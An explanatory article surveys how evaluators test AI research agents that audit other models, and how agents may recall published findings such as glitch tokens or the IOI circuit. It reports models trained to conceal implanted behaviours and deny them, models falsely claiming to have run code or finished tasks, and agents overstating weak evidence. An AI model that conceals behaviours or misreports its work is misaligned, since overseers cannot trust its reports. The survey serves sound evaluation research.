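# Research agents that recall published findings about AI models instead of rediscovering them

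## Natural quirks of released models and the problem with published answers

An AI research agent is a language model with tools and a working budget that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Such an agent can study other AI models. Developers already audit new models for unwanted behaviour before release, mostly by prompting them and reading the responses. This is laborious. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that a small change to a prompt can change the response a great deal, so a careful audit has to try many variations. Agents could take over much of this work. To test how well they do it, an evaluator needs models with unusual behaviour that the evaluator already knows about.

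The *agent* is the AI system under test. The *target model* is the model the agent has to investigate, usually by sending it prompts and sometimes also by reading its weights and internal activations. The target has a *quirk*, which is a specific, checkable and unexpected behaviour or internal feature. A grader, either a person or another language model, compares the agent's report with the known quirk.

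If the agent's report matches the quirk, the agent has the right answer. But when someone has already described the quirk publicly, the match doesn't show whether the agent rediscovered it or recalled it.

### Four ways to the same answer

Glitch tokens are a well-known example of a natural quirk. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, builds that vocabulary from a large sample of text. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, published in February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behaved abnormally when given certain tokens, now called glitch tokens. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other tokens produced evasions, insults or strings of unrelated letters.

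Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident. They had grouped the vocabulary into clusters by the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model) and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member. Over many runs, they kept getting the same handful of strange strings. They first thought these tokens lay closest to the origin of the embedding space, but this was wrong. They then guessed that many of them lay close to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings, and that held up.

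They then asked a GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each token in the vocabulary, and used pattern matching on the answers to rule out all but a few thousand tokens. They passed the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374, and sorted these into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". As a partial explanation, they proposed that the tokenizer's sample included text from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads that the more curated training text may have left out. The model would then have had almost no practice with those tokens.

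Now suppose an evaluator gives an agent access to davinci-instruct-beta and asks it to find inputs on which the model behaves strangely. The agent could come back with glitch tokens in any of these ways:

- By *recall*: it produces the published finding from its own weights, without evidence from the target model. It writes " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the first line of its notes because its training data contained the post, or some of the discussion that followed.
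- By *retrieval*: it finds the published answer during the test, for example with a web search for the model's name and "strange behaviour".
- By *informed guess*: it infers a correct answer from general knowledge or from cues in the task, with no memory of the particular finding. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed that under-trained tokens are prevalent across a diverse set of models. An agent that knows how developers make tokenizers can therefore predict that some tokens in almost any vocabulary will misbehave, and will usually be right, though it cannot yet say which ones.
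- By *rediscovery*: it reaches the finding through experiments on the target model that would have supported it without prior knowledge. Running the repeat test over the whole vocabulary would qualify.

Recall and experiment can mix within one run. An agent that remembers the post can send a single query, get "distribute" back and present this as an experimental result. The query is evidence that the string breaks the model, but the experiment doesn't explain why the agent tried that string out of 50,257 tokens, and choosing it was the hard part. Whether an evaluator should mark the agent down for this depends on what the score is for.

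Small details sometimes reveal whether an agent recalled a finding or rediscovered it. In a public thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one participant noted that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute" while text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse". An agent that reported "distribute" for text-davinci-002 would have shown that it was recalling the answer, not testing the model. Published answers also become outdated. Rumbelow and Watkins saw ChatGPT's response to " Smartstocks" change from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks and then to no answer at all, and on 14 February they added that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. This is a practical reason to prefer open-weight models as targets, since a downloaded copy stays the same.

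The thread's date also matters. It opened on 2 February 2023, while LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, an index page on the forum that carried the famous post, dates that post to 5 February. A quirk's *first public date* is the earliest day on which anyone described it publicly, including in forums and code repositories. Here it is no later than 2 February, and it may well be earlier, since the thread credits another user with the observation. An evaluator compares this date with the agent's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. Three days will rarely matter for that comparison, but informal reports of other quirks came many months before the paper.

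### Planting a quirk instead

An evaluator who worries about published answers could give a model a new quirk. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained or prompted to have a known quirk, so that the right answer is certain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection, with 56 models and 14 implanted behaviours, and was built to compare auditing tools. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

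All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, which Sheshadri and colleagues trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They implanted each behaviour in one of two ways, training the model either on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again by two methods, which gave four models per behaviour. This last step was necessary because, according to their summary of the work, the models trained on documents had confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%.

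An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with the target until the agent has generated 25,000 tokens, and then must make ten predictions. A language model judges whether any of them captures the implanted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Ten predictions leave a lot of room for informed guesses, since almost anyone listing ten things that might be wrong with a chatbot would include flattery and excessive deference.

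Sheshadri and colleagues state two limitations that affect the choice of cases. First, their targets are narrow fine-tunes, models given extra training aimed at one explicit behaviour. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that such training changes a small and interpretable part of the model's internal representations, and conclude that these models may be easier to audit than models in which a bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. Second, they did not remove the quirks that Llama 3.3 already had. An agent can therefore report something true and troubling about the target and still be marked wrong because it doesn't match the grader's recorded answer.

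Nobody has measured how large the first effect is, but AuditBench gives some idea of how much the method of planting matters. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in both. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which type most resembles a future frontier model. A planted behaviour can also turn out weak, so evaluators have to check what the training did even though they know what it was for. Kane and colleagues filtered models from the smaller, Qwen3-14B version of the suite by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the unmodified base, and kept seven.

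Evaluators also want *natural cases*, which test for quirks that arose in ordinary training rather than ones researchers implanted. The argument for them is mostly that they more closely resemble what occurs in production models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) argues this for methods that get truthful answers out of models. An implanted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test, or may be unlike whatever produces false answers in production models. The same concern applies to agents. An agent that learns to spot the traces of narrow fine-tuning will do well on AuditBench but may fail to find quirks in a model where nobody has implanted any.

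### A natural case and its answer key

Casademunt and colleagues also show how much work it takes to turn a natural quirk into something that can be graded. They study political censorship in open-weight models from Chinese developers. The censorship is natural in the sense that no researcher added it for a test, though the developers trained it in, presumably on purpose. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, the models sometimes refuse to answer and sometimes give false information. They occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts.

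The test set began with 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan, COVID and Xi Jinping. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each, 960 in total. Casademunt and colleagues put every question to Qwen3-32B five times and had another model score the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 100, with a refusal counting as 50. They took the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, with between 2 and 10 from each topic. They put 10 of these in a development set and the other 90 in the test set. Because false answers scored lower than refusals, this procedure favours questions the model answers falsely over questions it refuses to answer.

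The answer key came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects and answered each question 20 times. Casademunt and colleagues broke the answers into single facts, merged duplicates, had a third company's model verify each fact, and kept only facts that appeared in at least 3 of the 20 answers. That left over 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember June 1989, the key lists candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man. The grader marks each fact as mentioned, contradicted or absent in the target's response. The key was made carefully, but language models wrote and checked it, so it can contain their errors and omissions.

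An agent that sees the name "Qwen" in its instructions can write a passable report without investigating the model, because models from Chinese developers are widely known to censor Chinese politics. Researchers have written about this at length. Casademunt and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 alone, by Naseh and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 and by Rager and colleagues on how to discover forbidden topics automatically. The test set also relied on this knowledge. Before anyone had questioned Qwen3, GPT-5.2 was prompted to pick well-known aspects of each topic that Chinese models were likely to distort or refuse to discuss.

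An agent cannot learn the rate this way. Under plain prompting without a reasoning step, Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one reference fact in 36.6% of its responses and refused in only 6.4%. An agent that reported from general knowledge that the model refuses such questions would have been wrong about most of this test set. The other target, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, belongs to the same model family, but it contradicted a fact in 45.4% of responses, refused in 17.6%, and mentioned 14.1% of the reference facts, compared with 44.9% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B mentioned more facts and contradicted them less often even though the questions were the ones it had answered worst.

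General knowledge can also mislead. Casademunt and colleagues considered a third target, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, but dropped it because it produced falsehoods at a much lower rate than R1. Anyone reasoning from the name "DeepSeek" would have expected otherwise. A natural case therefore remains useful after its main finding is widely known, because agents can still be asked how often the behaviour occurs and where it stops, though these questions test measurement more than discovery.

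### Two more quirks from 2026

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found in *Gemma Needs Help* that Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B produces text that reads like emotional distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. They gave nine models puzzles, many of them impossible, along with factual and opinion questions, told each model several times that it was wrong, and had a language model score every response for frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of Gemma-3-27B's runs scored 5 or more, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so an agent that sent only single messages would probably have missed this behavior.

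The paper published the rates for Gemma-3-27B in March 2026, but the idea that Google's models fall into despair had been public since at least 2025. Soligo and colleagues say that others had documented the behaviour anecdotally, and cite 2025 press reports about Gemini, Google's closed model, deleting a user's project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. An agent with a cutoff between those dates could make a good guess about Gemma from what it had read about Gemini.

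The second quirk is much harder to find by chance. Chowdhury and colleagues reported in 2026 that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. They found this with a large automated search over prompts, but the test prompts that Kane and colleagues tried on the unmodified model showed no sign of it. Kane and colleagues then confirmed the finding by fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters. Their theory was that a model which already has a behaviour needs less training to show it openly. Updating 5% of the parameters produced 0.64 of the score reached by updating all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the prompt search had not found, the ratio was 0.00.

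This quirk has a drawback as a test case, because an agent can easily guess it even though it is difficult to find by experiment. Casademunt and colleagues mention that investigators had already caught OpenAI's o3 claiming to have completed tasks it had not done, and an agent could put "claims to have done things it has not done" in its report on almost any model.

| Quirk | Target model | Earliest known public description | Detailed write-up |
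|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot repeat certain tokens | GPT-2 and GPT-3 models | 2 February 2023, in a short thread | 5 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins |
| False answers and refusals on Chinese politics | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 2025 at the latest, for DeepSeek-R1 | 2026, Casademunt and colleagues |
| Text resembling distress after repeated rejection | Gemma-3-27B | 2025 at the latest, for Gemini | March 2026, Soligo and colleagues |
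| Claims to have run code | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues | 2026, the same work; Kane and colleagues confirmed it |

### Trust and exposure grow together

An evaluator can trust the answer to a natural case because people investigated the model and published what they found. But publication can also put the answer into an agent's training data, and agents in related kinds of test have recalled such answers. When Kane and colleagues used Gemma's distress as a known case, they made it a safer answer key but also put another description of it, with the model's full name, on the public web. The best-confirmed quirks will therefore tend to be the ones an agent has read about most often. An agent can't recall a quirk that nobody has described, but then the grader has nothing to compare the agent's report with.

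Model organisms avoid this problem only until their details are published. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, their training data and a table of all 14 behaviours, and an agent trained on that material could recognise PRISM-4 by name. A laboratory can train a new organism and keep its details private, but nobody can produce a new natural quirk on demand.

This matters because evaluators mostly want to know how well an agent can investigate new models, rather than whether it can state true things about Gemma. Sheshadri and colleagues hope that capable agents could help audit new models before deployment, when there are no published findings to recall or retrieve. The agent's experimental skill carries over to new models, and so, to some extent, do its informed guesses, since knowledge of how tokenizers go wrong also applies to new tokenizers.

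Suppose an agent gets 8 of 10 natural cases right, but remembered the paper in 5 of those 8. It found 3 of the 5 quirks it did not remember, so 60% is a better forecast than 80% of its success rate on a model that nobody has documented. The 60% is still uncertain. With five cases, one more success or failure moves it by 20 points, and the quirks that the agent did not remember may be the obscure ones, which could be harder to find than average.

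## An agent that already knew the circuit it was asked to explain

The 60% forecast works only if the evaluator can tell which quirks the agent remembered, and this is easy to get wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) report that the model behind their agent had memorised one of the findings it was supposed to reproduce, down to the positions of individual components. Nothing the model wrote during the investigation revealed this, and they found out only by asking it directly.

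This study belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how models work internally. The agent had to explain components inside a model rather than look for odd behaviour, but the test has the same form as one built on a natural case. It comes closest to demonstrating the recall problem directly.

### The published circuit

In the most important case, the agent was asked to explain a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens in a text to the current one, giving more weight to some tokens than to others. A *circuit* is a set of components such as attention heads, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour.

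In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the circuit GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure can solve the task: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

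Wang and colleagues matched these steps to groups of heads. Duplicate-token heads signal that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (the S is for "subject") use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Four more groups play supporting or opposing roles, bringing the circuit to 26 heads.

To find them, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. After finding the heads that acted directly on the output, they used the same method to find the heads that influenced those. As a check, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference. They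 acknowledged that they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that a targeted search had found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in its field and uses the published heads to check its own algorithms. The many replications make the circuit a good answer key, but they also mean that a recent model has probably seen it many times in training.

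### What the agent did

Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses. Two covered IOI, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. The other four covered comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. The researchers told their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which components belonged to each circuit, so it only had to explain what each one did.

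For each component, the agent received example prompts and some first measurements. It could then request three kinds of experiment:

- An attention map, which shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token.
- The logit lens, which reads a component's output as if it were already a prediction of the next token.
- Patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from a different prompt and records how the model's prediction changes.

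After every batch of results, the agent had to propose two to five hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them. Its instructions required it to use patching and to base its conclusions only on experimental results. It finished by writing a short description of the component, and a further step grouped components with the same function. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged how well the descriptions matched the published ones. Haklay and colleagues also used the same Claude model to run a one-shot baseline that followed a fixed workflow and could not revise its hypothesis or explore alternatives.

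The agent's work on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) looks like a real investigation. In the first measurements, the head put between 0.81 and 0.87 of its attention on the gift recipient's name. The agent proposed five explanations, one of them a simple rule about word position. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that name as the next word. This is close to what Wang and colleagues meant by a name mover, but the agent used its own wording and added the claim that the head doesn't respond to companies. Across the six tasks, the system appeared competitive with human experts.

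### What the models already knew

Haklay and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.1 the IOI circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access, and asked for everything it knew about the circuit. Claude named the paper and Wang, and listed heads by layer and number under five of the published groups. The list contains all 16 heads that the answer key places in those groups, plus two wrong ones, 1.4 and 2.2, in the duplicate-token group. This is also good evidence that interpretability research gets into training data, since Claude could hardly have guessed those numbers.

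Without that direct question, an evaluator could easily have missed the problem. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of the explanations avoided the original paper's terms, although the one-shot baseline once described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Haklay and colleagues were most surprised that neither system reproduced the findings perfectly, even though Claude could recite them. The agent may not always have recognised the circuit, because it worked from example sentences and a layer and head number, whereas the direct question named the circuit. Whatever the reason, mistakes in an agent's report are poor evidence that it worked without prior knowledge.

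The judge, GPT-5, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. It correctly identified heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but it listed two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads and credited the work to Anthropic, when Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A judge is given the published answer anyway, so recalling it provides no forbidden information. However, it might read the right mechanism into a vague description because it recalls what the description should say. How much this affected the scores is unknown.

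On the box-tracking task, by contrast, Claude said every time that it did not recognise the circuit and could not report the paper's findings. It often still described a plausible mechanism, in which early heads tie each object to its box, middle heads store the pairing, and late heads look up the box in question and copy out its object. This broadly agrees with the published account. In one published response, Claude also guessed that the heads were all in layers 0 to 11. The circuit is actually in LLaMA-7B, a larger model, and the heads that fetch the answer are in layers 14 to 29. That mistake would not have hurt the agent, because the test supplied the locations and asked only for the roles.

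So a model can fail a recall probe and still make an informed guess at much of the answer. Haklay and colleagues point out that this is easier in their setting, because the literature covers only a few well-studied behaviours and there are few mechanisms to choose from. A guess is more likely to be wrong in an open-ended search for quirks, at least when the quirk is unusual.

### Mixing noise into the evidence

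Knowing an answer doesn't prove that the agent used it. To find out whether the agent depended on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the GPT-2 Small IOI task. Whenever the agent requested an experiment, they took the true result and made a second version by shuffling its values. In an attention map, for example, the weights ended up on the wrong tokens. They then gave the agent a mixture of the two:

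(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the true result, and at α = 1 it sees only the shuffled one. The agent and the one-shot baseline each ran three times, with different random seeds, at every α level tested (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1). The accuracy of both systems changed little up to about 0.7 and fell substantially above it. An agent that ignored its experiments and recited the paper should have scored about the same at every level.

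The flat stretch has two possible explanations. Claude may have already known the right answer and kept giving it as the data got worse, or the true pattern may still have been visible through the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", and the shuffle moves that weight to "store". At α = 0.5, the two words get about 0.4 each. At 0.7, "Mary" gets about 0.24 and "store" about 0.56, so the wrong word gets more attention in this sentence. But the agent sees several sentences, and if the shuffle picks a different word each time, the recipient's name is the only one that repeatedly gets attention. A careful analyst with no memory of the paper could still spot the pattern.

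The fall above 0.7 is easier to interpret. At α = 1 Claude had the same memory as at α = 0 but did much worse, so Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot fully explain the systems' behaviour. That seems right, but real evaluations run at α = 0, and the test doesn't show how much memory helped there. The agent had instructions to rely on its results, so it may have used what it remembered as long as the results didn't contradict it.

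Shuffled data also tend to be incoherent, so the agent never had to choose between its memory and good evidence for a different answer. A better test would give it clean measurements from another head, such as a duplicate-token head labeled as head 9.9, and check which function it reports.

### When the published answer is wrong

Haklay and colleagues also found problems in the answer keys. The paper on box tracking labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay's team checked all 40 on 500 examples. Head 15.5 fit the label well. It attended most strongly to the correct object in 90% of cases, and its output never ranked a wrong object from the prompt first. But head 24.5 attended most strongly to the correct object in only 17% of cases, and its output ranked a wrong one first in 66%.

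An agent that measured head 24.5 and described it accurately could lose marks, while one that repeated the published label would get full credit, so errors in the answer key reward recall over experiment. These errors can also reveal that an agent is recalling, as when the agent in the glitch-token example reports "distribute" for a model that outputs "disperse".

As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change as the distance between them. From these distances they calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the experts' grouping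 scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The score avoids mistakes in the published labels but doesn't address recall, because an agent that recited the experts' groups would score 0.21 without running an experiment. Haklay and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept.

### Where memory can enter an investigation

These results suggest several points at which an agent's or a judge's memory can affect a test:

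- *Naming the answer.* The agent writes down the published finding, as Claude did when asked about IOI.
- *Narrowing the hypotheses.* The agent considers only mechanisms like those it has read about. This needs no memory of the particular paper.
- *Choosing the experiments.* One of the agent's IOI experiments used prompts that mention the same person twice, to see whether position or identity mattered more. The published circuit depends on exactly this kind of repetition. But every example sentence repeats a name, so a good researcher might well have tried it too, and the transcript can't settle which it was.
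- *Interpreting weak evidence.* The agent treats an ambiguous or negative result as confirmation because it knows how the experiment is supposed to turn out.
- *Biasing the judge.* The grader gives a vague report credit for details that the grader itself remembers.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) contains a possible example of an agent reading weak evidence too generously. The paper evaluates 30 interpretability projects, including ten in which an agent tried to replicate established work. In the IOI replication, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues' circuit had retained 87%. The agent nevertheless concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis.

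Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have memorised the existing work. That is plausible, but the agent's task also included the paper's hypothesis, which could have had the same effect. Agents also overclaim on questions with no known answer. In an open-ended project on how models deal with unanswerable questions, an agent presented a circuit as important even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. An inflated conclusion is therefore a reason to distrust an agent's report, but isn't enough to show that the agent recalled the answer.

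### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both date from 2025. The closest test of later models is in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), for which Khan, Kohli and colleagues ran agents on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller Qwen model. It does not show whether these models remember IOI, because Khan and colleagues left out both IOI tasks in their source collection. They cite Haklay and colleagues for the concern that agents might rely on memorised conclusions. There is no obvious reason to expect newer models to know the circuit less well.

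They instead used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs, so every component's role is known from the program. The best agents chose the right category for 79% of components and correctly described the overall task for 83% of the models. The agents had no famous circuit to recall, but they could still guess what a model did. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their own step-by-step agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Sonnet model. Claude Code intervened on the target's components in only 15 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Both agents got the overall task right equally often, about 77% of the time.

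Khan and colleagues also tested their agents on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model, uses to add three numbers. The paper describing the circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the agents' underlying models, so recall is unlikely, though the agents could still draw on earlier work about arithmetic in language models. Human raters marked Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct on 8 of the 10 components, GPT-5.4 on 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1. Gemini, which had written the best-rated descriptions for the small transformers, often mistook signals that merely accompanied the right answer for causes of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that some agents can explain a natural circuit without having read about it.

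## Testing what an agent knows before it examines the model

Haklay and colleagues learned that Claude knew the IOI circuit by asking it directly. An evaluator can do the same for every case in a test with a *closed-book probe*, in which the evaluator asks the agent for the finding before giving it access to the target model or the web. An agent that states the finding at this stage doesn't need experiments to state it again later.

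The probe takes few resources because the agent runs no experiments, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator words the question and what counts as a correct answer. The best-documented examples of such probes come from the physical and social sciences, so an evaluator has to adapt them to model quirks.

### How to run the probe

1. *Take away outside information.* Keep the model version, system prompt and reasoning settings of the real test, but remove the tools, web access, files and any memory of earlier sessions. Start a new session for every run, so that one answer can't prompt the next.
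2. *Ask at three levels of cue.* Give the agent only the target model's name, then the name and the type of behaviour, then the full text of the real task.
3. *Repeat each question.* Answers vary from run to run, and a single one shows little. Ten runs per level is a reasonable minimum.
4. *Grade with the real rubric.* Use the same grader and answer key, and allow the same number of predictions. If the agent may list ten predictions in the real test, as in AuditBench, it should list ten here too. The grader shouldn't know which reports come from the probe.

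For Gemma's distress under repeated rejection, the three levels might look like this:

| Cue level | What the evaluator asks | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model name only | What unusual behaviours does Gemma-3-27B have? | The agent connects this quirk with this model, so recall is likely if the quirk is unusual |
| Name and type of behaviour | Does Gemma-3-27B show any unusual emotional behaviour? | Either a memory that needed a cue, or a guess that the cue made easier |
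| Full task text | The instructions of the real test, with a note that the agent must write its report without experiments | The score that an agent can reach without evidence from the target |

The name-only question gives the agent the least information, so it best separates recall from informed guessing. It still can't separate the two for common faults such as flattery.

Adding the type of behaviour to the question helps an agent recall a quirk it has read about, but it also makes guessing easier. A rise in correct answers between these two levels could therefore come from recall or from better guessing. Asking an older model the same questions can help distinguish the two.

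The score on the full task text is the right baseline for the real test, since the difference between the two scores is what the experiments added. If an agent fails with the shorter cues but succeeds with the full text, the instructions probably reveal the answer, and the evaluator can reword the task before paying for the real runs. For Gemma, an instruction to hold long conversations and keep rejecting the model's answers would nearly reveal the answer.

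### Formulas that models could write without data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a large closed-book probe, which they call a cold-recall audit, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Their benchmark has 118 problems from six disciplines, each with real data and at least one published formula. In the main test, an agent analyses the data in Python and proposes its own formula. In the audit, the model received the quantity to predict and the input variables, with their names, symbols, units, descriptions and typical ranges, but no data, citation or paper text. It had to write the standard formula as a short Python function.

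Fourteen models each tried every problem five times. GPT-4.1 compared each attempt with the best published formula. A match required the same variables, exponents, number of terms and type of function, but the values of the coefficients could differ. A model was counted as having recalled the formula if at least three of its five attempts matched.

Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models, 61 by only some of them, and 46 by none. The 11 include the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. The share of formulas each model recalled ranged from 15.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 44.1% (Claude Opus 5.5). GPT-6, which had the best scores in the main test, recalled 33.9%.

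Huang and colleagues ran two checks that are worth copying. They first ran the same probe on an older benchmark of textbook physics formulas, which models ought to know. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 58.8% of those formulas, compared with 28.3% of the formulas in the new benchmark. An evaluator of quirks could likewise include a famous one, such as the " SolidGoldMagikarp" token, to confirm that the probe can detect recall. The researchers also had five experts relabel 135 of the judge's decisions. The judge matched the experts' majority label on 89% of them, and agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

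They then compared recall with performance in the main test. On the 11 formulas that every model recalled, agents matched the published formula in 49% of cases and beat it in 12%. On the 46 that none recalled, they matched it in 16% and beat it in 36%. Agents may tend to settle for a formula they remember, but famous formulas may also be harder to improve on, so the comparison doesn't prove that recall made the agents perform worse.

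In a second version of the test, which gives clearer evidence, Huang and colleagues changed each published law, for example by adding a term, and had agents query a simulator that followed the altered law. Agents recovered the published part in 92% of cases when every model had recalled it, and in 61% when none had. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of cases, whether or not models knew the original. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen models found the published part and none found the rest. Recall seems to have helped agents find what was already in the literature, but hardly helped them find what was new. This supports asking an agent what the limits of a known quirk are, as well as whether the quirk exists.

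The word "recalled" is somewhat too strong here, because a model that knows some physics may work out a simple formula from the variables and their units without remembering it. The audit therefore counts informed guesses together with recall. This is fine for finding problems that agents can solve without looking at the data, but it matters more if an evaluator wants to say that an agent had read a particular paper.

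The three-out-of-five rule is also lenient. A model that writes the right formula in one attempt out of five on average has only about a 6% chance of matching three or more times, so the audit would almost always count the formula as unknown. Yet an agent that could test five such attempts against the data would have about a 67% chance of including the right one, if the attempts were independent. An agent investigating a quirk can also try out many ideas, so evaluators should report how often the agent named the quirk and treat even one correct answer to the name-only question as a warning.

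### Asking for a number

A published number is much harder to guess than a general finding. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, which tested whether language models can reproduce published studies from the original data. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a usable estimate for 169 of 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. Of those 169, it reached the original conclusion in 80% and came within 0.05 of the original effect size in 24%. Effect size was measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

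All the studies came out between 2009 and 2018, so Claude could have read any of them in training. To check whether it had, Holtdirk and colleagues gave it each paper's reference and main claim without the data. They asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper had found, and what the main test statistic was. They would flag a paper as possibly contaminated if the recalled effect size was within 0.05 of the published one. Claude said it knew 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled was even within 0.20 of the published one.

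This is fairly good evidence that Claude was not recalling effect sizes, but it doesn't rule out other help from memory. The prompt told Claude not to guess and asked for the statistic only if Claude said it knew the paper, so the probe hardly tested the other 166. A model can also remember that an effect was positive but forget how large it was. Remembering the direction would have been enough for the 80% agreement on conclusions, and the claim in the task already stated it. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that having read a study could help a model interpret the task or write suitable code even if it can't recall the result.

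The same reasoning applies to quirks. If an agent gives the published frustration rate for Gemma-3-27B in a closed-book probe, it has almost certainly read the paper or a summary of it. If it gives no figure, or a wrong one, that is only weak evidence against recall, because it may still know that Gemma becomes distressed, which is all it needs for a correct report. The main question should therefore be about the finding itself, with the number as an extra question.

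### Two probes that flagged the wrong things

An informal online exchange in 2026 shows how easily a probe can measure something other than what was intended. A team tested how well language models could predict the follow-up experiments in AI safety papers. They hid everything except the main finding in four recent papers and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. To check for recall, they showed each model the same shortened papers and asked whether it recognised the work and remembered the hidden experiments.

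Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to recognise one of the papers, so the team excluded both models from that paper's results. A commenter pointed out that these claims made no sense. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before the paper came out in December, and the newer and stronger Claude Fable 5 had not claimed to recognise it. The team agreed that both claims were probably false. A model's claim to recognise something is therefore weak evidence unless the model also gives details that the evaluator can check.

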